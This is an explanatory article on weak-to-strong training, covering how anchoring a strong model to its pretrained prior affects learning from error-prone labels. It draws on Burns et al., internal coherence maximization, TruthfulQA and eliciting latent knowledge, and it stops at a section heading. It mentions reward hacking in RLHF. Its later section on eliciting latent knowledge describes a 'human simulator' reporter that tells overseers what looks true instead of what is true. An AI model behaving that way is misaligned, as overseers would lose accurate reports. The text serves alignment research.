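# Anchoring a strong model to its pretrained beliefs when training it on weak labels

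## Training a strong model on weak labels, and ways to hold it near its starting point

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable AI model, the strong student, to do a task using answers from a less capable weak supervisor, which may be a smaller model or a person. These answers, called weak labels, include mistakes. The student may learn the task and become more accurate than its supervisor, or it may learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The difference matters in AI alignment, the field of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because people increasingly have to train models on work they cannot fully check.

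The student has been pretrained on a great deal of text, so it can often already give sensible answers to the questions the labels address. Several methods exploit this through anchoring, which is any training or averaging step that keeps the student close to the answers it gave, or the weights it had, before fine-tuning.

### What a pretrained model starts with

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next fragment better. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, each with a label that gives the desired answer.

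A base model can often do a task without fine-tuning. For example, a researcher can write a prompt with a science question, a proposed answer, and an instruction to reply 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, then read off the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "0". This is a zero-shot prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, used "zero-shot" for tests with a plain-language instruction, no worked examples and no change to the weights. The strong model's pretrained prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to answers before any fine-tuning on the weak labels. The model's "beliefs" is only shorthand for these probabilities.

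A hard label is a single answer, while a soft label gives probabilities, such as 0.7 for "correct" and 0.3 for "incorrect", and so shows how confident the supervisor is. This extra information can improve accuracy a lot. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a speech model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% test accuracy with hard labels and 57.0% with soft labels from a model that had seen all the data. Training on all the data with hard labels gave 58.9%. But soft labels can also pass on a supervisor's bias in finer detail, because the extra information reflects the supervisor's own beliefs.

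### The experiment and its measure

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) set up the experiment that most later work copies. To study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the people. They split each of 22 text-classification datasets in half, keeping related questions together. They fine-tuned the small model on the true labels of one half, ran it on the other half, and kept its probabilities as soft weak labels. Then they fine-tuned a large model on those labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling. All the models were from the GPT-4 family of base models, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

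The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student at 57% would have a PGR of −0.15. PGR is unreliable when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. If the supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling at 61%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 1.

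With plain fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues often got a PGR above 0.5 for their largest students on the text tasks. They usually got about 0.1 on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 within five days.

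### Why perfect imitation recovers nothing

A student that copied its supervisor on every test question would have the same accuracy as the supervisor, so its PGR would be zero. Yet a perfect copy is the best solution to the training problem, because fine-tuning minimizes the mismatch between the student's answers and the weak labels. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes the same observation about methods that train a student to match a weak teacher's word probabilities, where the optimum is the teacher itself or a target derived from it. Burns and colleagues expect plain fine-tuning to produce a perfect copy if given unlimited data. Real training runs stop well before that point, although some last long enough for the student to start picking up the supervisor's errors.

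So the gain must come from something other than a good fit to the labels. This implies that success depends on the student not fitting its labels too well, according to EleutherAI, an open research group that repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B as the student and the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor.

Pretraining probably makes up the difference. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in pretraining. They trained 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly documented models, to judge which reply is more helpful or less harmful. The labels came from a model of about one billion parameters. Students from the earliest checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat this supervisor. Later ones beat it,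 and their accuracy rose and then levelled off. This is good evidence that the starting point matters on these tasks, though Yao and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work in which a student beats its supervisor without pretraining, for instance through strong regularization (limits on how closely a model can fit its training data).

### Why the pattern of errors matters more than their number

If labels are wrong at random 20% of the time, then among many similar questions whose true answer is yes, about 80% will be labeled "yes". The best-fitting prediction is a 0.8 probability of yes, which rounds to the right answer. If the supervisor is instead wrong on every question containing a negation, and these questions make up 20% of the data, label accuracy is still 80%. But the best fit to these labels gets every negated question wrong, and more data only makes the pattern easier to learn.

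Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, derive an exact version of this for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. A student with d input features and n training examples, fitted to a teacher's answers, has an expected squared error (beyond the unavoidable noise in outcomes) of

B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

where B is the average squared size of the teacher's systematic error and τ² is the variance of its random error. With d = 10, τ² = 1 and B = 0.05, going from 111 examples to 1,011 cuts the random part from 0.1 to 0.01. The systematic part stays at 0.05 however many examples the student gets. Agreement with the teacher does not reveal it either, because a student that has absorbed the bias agrees with the teacher very well.

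*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows, however, that a linear student picks up only the part of its supervisors' systematic error that it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The result depends only on whether the larger error lies in a direction the student can express. A large neural network can express almost any pattern, so for such a student the practical question is probably how easily it learns a given pattern.

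Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels. In the simplest version, they trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of a GPT-4-family model as it processed SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. The student improved very little on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. They then randomly flipped true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In another run, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered to about that supervisor's own accuracy, which means that it learned to ignore the random flips but still reproduced the supervisor's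 systematic errors.

They also fine-tuned full models on several sets of labels with identical error rates. One set came from a real weak model. For the others they started from true labels and flipped random examples, the longest, the shortest, those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied wildly between the sets. The course of training differed as well:

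| Source of the errors | What tended to happen during training |
|---|---|
| Random flips | The student kept improving |
| A real weak model | The student improved at first, then began to learn the supervisor's errors |
| Flips on the longest questions | The student learned the errors much sooner |

None of these is a human error pattern, and the OpenAI team warns that random noise in particular is a poor substitute for human supervisors' mistakes. But the contrast between random and patterned errors also appears in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), in which a model learned to add longer and longer numbers by training on its own answers. At comparable accuracy, the model's own mistakes harmed further training more than random wrong numbers did.

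Anchoring is of interest because a weak supervisor's errors can be systematic. More examples mostly compensate for random errors, but more labels from the same supervisor don't help with systematic ones, so the student needs another source of information. The pretrained prior is one such source, and consulting it takes almost no extra work.

### Where an anchor can act

One place is the student's outputs. The usual tool is a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

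KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

with the sum running over the possible answers y. The trainer adds β × KL(student‖pretrained) to the ordinary loss, and a larger β holds the student closer to its original answers. The order of the two distributions matters. If p gives two answers 90% and 10%, and q gives them 50% each, KL(p‖q) is about 0.37 and KL(q‖p) about 0.51. The penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a model to write replies that score well under a learned model of human preferences. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives it two purposes there: preserving prior knowledge and limiting reward hacking, meaning replies that exploit flaws in the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the reference model as a language prior. But the reference in RLHF is usually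 a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, and the penalty works against a reward instead of a set of weak labels, so the analogy is loose.

An anchor can also act on the weights, after training has finished. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take the weights θ₀ of the original model and the weights θ₁ of the fine-tuned one and compute

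θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The method was meant to stop fine-tuning on true labels from making image classifiers worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. If fine-tuning has changed only a final linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' output scores. This generally isn't true when fine-tuning changes the whole network, so one has to test whether the average of two good models is also good.

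A third option is to restrict what training can change. A linear probe leaves the pretrained network unchanged and fits a linear classifier to its activations, so it can only use features the network already has. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets every layer change, but only by adding a low-rank matrix, which is built from a small number of independent directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 update has about 66,000 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Some nominally unanchored experiments already restrict training in one of these ways. EleutherAI used rank-8 LoRA for all its fine-tuning, and Yao and colleagues fitted a linear layer on top of a frozen network.

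Finally, the trainer can change the targets. A blended label is a weighted average of the weak label and the strong model's own prediction:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × own prediction

If the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.3, the pretrained model gives it 0.9 and α is 0.5, the student trains towards 0.6, so the label now favours "correct" instead of "incorrect". The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues is a variant of this blending that replaces the student's original predictions with its current ones, rounded to 0 or 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, adding a penalty of β × KL(pretrained‖student) is mathematically the same as blending in the pretrained probabilities with α = β/(1 + β), so β = 1 gives an even mix.

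### When the starting point is worth keeping

All of these methods pull the student towards its prior whether or not the prior is right. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the weak labels are right 60 times, the pretrained model is right 70 times, and the two disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 30, so the model must be right on 20 and the labels on 10. Leaning towards the prior therefore helps on balance. If the two accuracies were swapped, it would hurt, unless the model's confidence showed which of its answers to trust. Both are wrong on 20 of the remaining 70 questions, so no mixture of the two can be expected to fix those.

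Both situations occur in practice. Burns and colleagues found that some students trained on chess puzzles with much weaker supervisors were less accurate than the same model zero-shot, so they would have done better to ignore their labels. Wen and colleagues report a method that relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions. It carried over from chat preferences to checking mathematics but failed on checking code, where those predictions were much weaker.

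An anchor helps only where the starting beliefs are better than the labels, and people disagree about how often that happens and why. One view is that the pretrained model already contains the answer, so the weak labels need only indicate which question to answer. Another is that the pretrained model reproduces what people say, so an anchor preserves common human errors along with human knowledge. A third view is that anchoring is ordinary regularization. It helps by keeping the student from fitting the labels too closely, and hidden knowledge isn't needed to explain the benefit.

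## The view that the pretrained model already knows the answer

A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, nobody has to teach it to tell good code from bad. The supervisor only has to indicate that they want this judgement, and even an error-prone supervisor may manage that. Burns and colleagues give this argument for expecting weak-to-strong training to work at all. The argument depends on the wanted concept being salient, meaning easy to draw out of the model's existing representations.

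Poor labels could be enough to pick out the right concept from those the student already has. Suppose the student could readily use any of 1,000 concepts to sort examples into two equal groups, and a supervisor labels 500 examples with 70% accuracy. The right concept agrees with about 350 of the labels. An unrelated concept agrees with about 250, with a standard deviation of 11, so even the best-matching unrelated concept would very rarely reach 300. But if "what this supervisor would say" is also among the 1,000, it agrees with all 500 labels and so fits them better than the right concept does.

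So the argument also depends on the true concept being more salient than the supervisor's mistakes. If it is, an anchor should help, because a student kept near its starting point can learn the true concept more easily than the mistakes. Burns and colleagues similarly suggest that drawing out the right concept should not require changing the model very much.

### What a prompt can draw out

If the pretrained model already has the knowledge, a good prompt should work about as well as fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues tested this with true labels on seven of their text tasks, comparing zero-shot prompts, prompts with five labelled examples, and full fine-tuning. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes, but with the largest models, five-example prompts rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science or ethics, so most of the knowledge it used must have come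 from pretraining.

Accuracy was lower when the five examples in the prompt had weak labels, and it improved with a better supervisor. For the largest students, though, prompting with five weakly labelled examples did at least as well as plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat both.

The chess students that fell below their own zero-shot accuracy are a more direct example of labels damaging what a model could already do. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included move lists from games between fairly strong players (rated 1800 or higher). Burns and colleagues presented their chess puzzles in the same format, so predicting the solution was close to what the models had been trained to do in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 50,000 puzzles labelled by a much weaker model made some of the models worse at predicting solutions.

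Correct labels can have a milder version of this effect. When the same team fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, the models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as the zero-shot model or slightly worse.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models had probably seen similar questions before. Burns and colleagues think the pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, and they expect this to help prompting more than fine-tuning. Knowledge that a model gets from people's answers to similar questions may not extend to questions nobody has answered.

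One of their experiments avoids the problem. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label 40,000 photographs, and trained a linear classifier on the features of DINO, a stronger vision model pretrained without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. DINO had learned features that separate the categories well, but it can't have learned the category names from its pretraining. I think the view is more defensible in this weaker sense of "already knows", where the model has the distinctions and learns from the labels which of them to use.

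If the pretrained model already knows the answer, making the relevant distinctions more salient should help a student even without better labels. Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning had worked worst. Before using the weak labels, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. However, some of those replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra training may also have taught the student something new.

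### Doing without the supervisor

If labels only indicate which concept to use, perhaps a coherent set of labels can be found without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a method for this called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It labels a set of questions using only the pretrained model, by searching for the labels with the highest score

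U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is a question with a proposed answer, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. For instance, ten labels that the model predicts with probability 0.9 each contribute −1.1 (using natural logarithms), while ten that look arbitrary to it, at 0.5 each, contribute −6.9.

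Labels can score well on predictability alone just by all being the same. If every label is "true", the model may predict each one with probability 0.95, which gives −0.5 and beats both of the other sets. Counting contradictions prevents this with very simple rules, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, or that reply A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

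The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to examples already labelled. The search can also return to an old label and revise it.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and take whichever label the model now considers most probable.
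4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new labels if U has gone up. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep them anyway with probability exp(Δ/T). The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the search can escape from a bad start but later rarely accepts a worse set.

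The pretrained model is then fine-tuned on the result like any other labelled dataset. On three tasks, Wen and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning Llama 3 models on labels from outside:

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions that attract common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Benchmark's true labels | 92.0% | 90.9% |
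| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | Benchmark's true labels | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | One crowdworker per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The team was suspicious enough of these results to rerun the experiment on copies of the data with the labels removed. ICM also beat human labels at guessing an author's gender, a task people do badly.

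The table leaves out the zero-shot results, which matter most for anchoring. With a carefully tuned zero-shot prompt, the same base models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 48% on the maths task and 50% on Alpaca. Guessing would give about 50% on each. The models could make these distinctions, but their zero-shot predictions barely showed it. Anchoring the student to those predictions would have pulled it towards random guessing. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with their search, which often got stuck when they started it from zero-shot predictions for every example. So even if a pretrained model already knows the answer, its predictions from a plain prompt may not be a good anchor. A prompt containing a coherent set of examples might supply a much better one.

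Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama was simply insensitive to wrong labels. They corrupted true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels worked substantially better. This is the reverse of the usual finding that random errors do less harm than systematic ones. I suspect that ICM's errors follow the model's own version of the concept, so the examples are still consistent with each other, and that a prompt holds too few examples for random errors to average out.

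Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and counted that one as better. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely notice the word "sun", so it failed because nothing indicated that the word mattered. This supports the idea that labels serve to indicate a concept, and shows that someone has to indicate it. Anchoring the model to its pretrained beliefs would work against the supervisor here even if every label were right, because the model's initial view of good poetry has nothing to do with the word "sun".

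A test on a larger model suggests that a few thousand good labels can do more than point a model to what it already knows. Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons, labelled either by ICM or by people working to production standards. The human labels gave higher accuracy on average. On two difficult test sets, one on chat and one on maths, most of the reward models were close to guessing, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. But training on 5,000 ICM labels beat training on only 512 human labels by 6%. Assistants trained against the two kinds of reward model scored about the same overall, though the ICM one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

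### When the knowledge appears

If the student's advantage comes from pretraining, it should be absent when pretraining starts and grow as pretraining continues. Yao and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model and with saved checkpoints of real language models.

In the mathematical model, each input is a random point in d-dimensional space. The points are spread equally in every direction except one, where they are spread more widely (a "spiked" Gaussian distribution). That direction represents the dominant concept in unlabelled data. The right answer depends only on where the point lies along a "true" direction, which may be close to or far from the dominant one. Pretraining finds the direction of greatest spread, without labels. Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's direction in small steps to fit the answers of a supervisor whose direction is somewhat wrong.

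A student that starts in a random direction gets nowhere, even with true labels. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true one, and for the difficult kind of task Yao and colleagues assume, the noise drowns out what little signal there is. For a student that starts close enough, they prove that the expected squared distance from the true direction after T steps is at most

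c·D₀ + (1 − c)·D∞, where c = (1 − δμ/d)ᵀ

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. D₀ is the largest squared distance at which the student may start. As training continues, c shrinks and the limit slides from D₀ down towards

D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

δ sets the step size, G measures the noise from individual examples, μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and φ is the supervisor's bias. Smaller steps reduce the first part of D∞ but not the second. The student improves and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. This is an upper limit on the student's error, so it doesn't prove on its own that the student beats its supervisor.

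In simulations, Yao and colleagues measure alignment with the true direction on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is unrelated, and they set the supervisor's alignment at 0.5. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 had much lower error than the supervisor, levelled off, and then drifted slowly back towards the supervisor's error with further training. A student that started at 0.1 never caught up. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the successful students were closer to the truth than the supervisor before they saw any labels. An alignment of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.77 from the truth, against 1.0 for the supervisor.

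In the more informative simulation, the student started with an alignment of about 0.4, below its supervisor's 0.5, and still overtook it when the step size was right. Neither had the answer, but their errors probably partly cancelled. If their errors are unrelated, the direction halfway between student and supervisor has an alignment of (0.4 + 0.5)/√2.4, or about 0.58, which is higher than either. An anchor that keeps the student partway between its prior and its labels could therefore be useful even when the prior is the worse of the two.

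Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a similar case in small neural networks. The target has an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part, but a pretrained student learns that part from the teacher and keeps the hard part from pretraining. They also describe two ways a student can outperform its teacher through regularization. In the first, the student compensates for the teacher's insufficient regularization, which requires no pretrained knowledge. In the second, the student's regularization suits the task better, an advantage that may come from its architecture or from better pretraining.

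The rise and plateau that Yao and colleagues saw across the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints fit their mathematical model. To find out what predicts success, they compared the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints with that of a linear probe fitted to true labels. The probe's accuracy accounted for 90% and 66% of the variance in the student's accuracy for Pythia on the two tasks, and for 56% and 44% for OLMo. The model's ordinary text-prediction loss accounted for 26% to 45%, and did as well as the probe in only one of the four cases. These results seem to support the view that weak labels draw out distinctions the model has already formed, but the students were themselves linear layers on a frozen network, so they differed from the probe in little except their labels. A strong correlation was therefore to be expected, and it may not hold when fine-tuning changes the whole network.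 The only tasks were helpfulness and harmlessness, on which a model could do well just by learning what people tend to approve of.

### Whether the pretrained model is the best prior available

ICM works only if the most coherent labels are also mostly right. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They take a complete set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as

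χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Its negative, −χ, is the number of bits needed to encode the set using the model. ICM's predictability term is closely related, but it conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

Coherence matters because it limits overfitting. Suppose N of the questions, drawn at random, have correct labels. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies

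|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the labelled ones| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe can differ by at most 15 percentage points, and a set that takes 200 bits can differ by at most 45. If two sets fit the labels equally well, the more coherent one has the stronger guarantee.

The number of bits depends on the prior used to describe the answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee is best for the prior with the smallest KL(D‖prior), where D is the distribution of correct answers. Pretraining reduces this sort of divergence on the largest sample of data anyone has, so they conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns a lower bound on accuracy and requires δ to be extremely small, and that they did not compare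 their method with alternatives such as a KL penalty.

I think the larger problem is applying the theorem to the pretrained model. In the theorem, D produces correct answers, but pretraining fits a model to what people write. Suppose 70% of the texts on some question give the wrong answer. A model that matches the texts perfectly gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, and its divergence from the data is zero. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of about 1.03, so pretraining would push it away from the truth. Being close to the data means being close to the truth only where people mostly write true things, or where the rest of the data somehow exposes the errors.

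Qiu and colleagues rely on the second possibility, arguing that a false belief usually conflicts with other things the model has learned, so a set of answers containing it will be less coherent. In one experiment, they had GPT-5 write honest solutions to advanced maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them individually. But the honest solutions predicted one another better than the deceptive ones did, and a score based on this favoured them. This is encouraging because the small model presumably couldn't follow the mathematics. However, GPT-5 invented these errors on request, and each had to fit with a body of correct mathematics. A popular misconception may come with supporting claims that people also repeat, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether coherence is enough to identify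 the truth.

Their experiments also suggest that a search for coherence itself needs an anchor. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer 100 maths problems repeatedly, using its latest answers to other problems as examples. Some early runs collapsed into a narrow range of poor answers. The runs became steadier when half of the sampling used the original prompt, a change the team compares to adding a KL penalty. With this change, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds in the best setting.

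The best evidence for their reply is probably ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular errors, using labels that came from the model alone. It shows that a base model can sometimes separate true answers from common false ones without being told which are which, although the search may have found some other salient feature that happens to coincide with truth in that dataset.

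## The view that the pretrained model repeats what people say

If most people who write about knuckle cracking say it causes arthritis, a model pretrained to predict text should predict that the next writer will say so too. On this view, a pretrained prior consists of beliefs about text, and anchoring a model to it preserves the errors people commonly write.

Suppose a weak supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, but the pretrained model gives it only 0.2 because the myth appeared many times in its training data. An even blend of the two is 0.4, so anchoring turns a correct label into a wrong one.

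A better pretrained model might not help. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why language models give false answers. The first is that the model has not learned a task well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). More training or a larger model should fix errors like this. The second is that the false answer is likely in the training text, in which case it is called an imitative falsehood. A model that fits the text more closely should produce more of these.

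### The TruthfulQA benchmark

To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right, leaving 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model first. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

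A person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, managed 58%. With the standard prompt, larger GPT-3 models did worse:

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
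| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so a model can score well by saying nothing useful. The smallest model was the most truthful partly because it was often vague, and it gave fewer answers that were both true and informative than the largest model did (last column). But larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, where being vague isn't an option, and no model did significantly better than guessing on it.

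Lin and colleagues kept some of their questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, which exaggerated the decline in truthfulness with model size but didn't create it. On the 380 questions they hadn't tried out, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, then rose slightly to 0.284 for the largest. The GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in the filtering, showed a similar decline. When the team changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception, larger models did better. This is fairly good evidence that the larger models were repeating misconceptions rather than being confused by odd wording.

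### Larger models stopped doing worse

In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues report that truthfulness slowly began to rise again among the largest models of three newer families. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found the same pattern when they tested PaLM on eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the earlier tests. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six of the tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

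Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a "distractor task" alongside the intended one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models learn to ignore it. On TruthfulQA the distractor would presumably be giving the most familiar answer. They did not test the distractor explanation, but a single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on the remaining four tasks, which suggests that the models had partly misunderstood the tasks.

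In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), the TruthfulQA team reported that scores now seemed to improve with model size even for base models, although base models still trailed chat models of similar general ability. The strongest model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the benchmark with two answers per question. So the prediction that models repeat popular falsehoods more often as they get better at predicting text looks wrong, at least as a general rule.

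The evidence supports a weaker version of the view, that a pretrained model sometimes judges claims by how true they sound. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests models at successive points in pretraining. It prompts them with examples that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tests them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that judges by how plausible a claim sounds will do badly on this test. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between judging by plausibility and judging by truth, instead of steadily getting better at telling the two apart. An anchor to one of these checkpoints might therefore favour the truth, while an anchor to a slightly later one favours what sounds true.

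Larger models may also be slightly easier to mislead with bad examples. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), as Qwen3 base models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy at learning from examples in a prompt rose from 45% to 72%. But the rate at which they stuck to reality when the examples were misleading fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

### How much TruthfulQA scores mean

The original multiple-choice version often listed several paraphrases of the same false answer, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The two-answer version fixed that, but surface features of the answers still help identify the true one. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The best score on one public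 leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, though that score measures something different and came from a model with only 8 billion parameters. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly unavoidable, since the right response to a question about a myth is often "no". *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

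These flaws make it harder to interpret the 90.9% that ICM reached on TruthfulQA without outside labels. "Answers that begin with no" is a coherent way to label the data, and a search for coherent labels could start from it. The six features can't account for the whole result. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the answers alone got closer to ICM's score, reaching 83% in a test that Namjoo and colleagues cite from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). That doesn't necessarily mean it exploited flaws in the dataset, because many of the answers are complete claims, like "Coughing can help stop a heart attack", which a model can judge without the question.

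### The human simulator

TruthfulQA is about what a model says before anyone trains it on labels. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what a model will learn from labels that people provide. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To predict the video correctly, the model must in some sense have worked out that tampering will happen. The developers therefore train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?"

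They can only train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters would fit this training data:

- The direct translator takes what the model has worked out about the vault and puts it in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that.

If people always label the training cases correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so the data doesn't favour the honest one. They differ only on plans too complicated for people to follow, where the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe.

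Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better than the direct translator does. This is normal in weak-to-strong training, since weak labels are imperfect by definition.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that direct translation is a more natural solution for training to find than human simulation, because the model already understands the situation. But they want a method that works even in the worst case. They consider several ways of regularizing the reporter to favor honest answers, and argue that none is sufficient.

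The argument may be more worrying for language models than for the imaginary vault. The vault's model predicts video, and its reporter would have to learn from the labels how people reason. A base model is pretrained to predict what people write, so it already contains much of a human simulator. An anchor discourages large changes, but switching to "what a person would say" may be a very small change. A student could then stay close to its pretrained prior and still copy its supervisor's mistakes.

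### When another feature stands out more than truth

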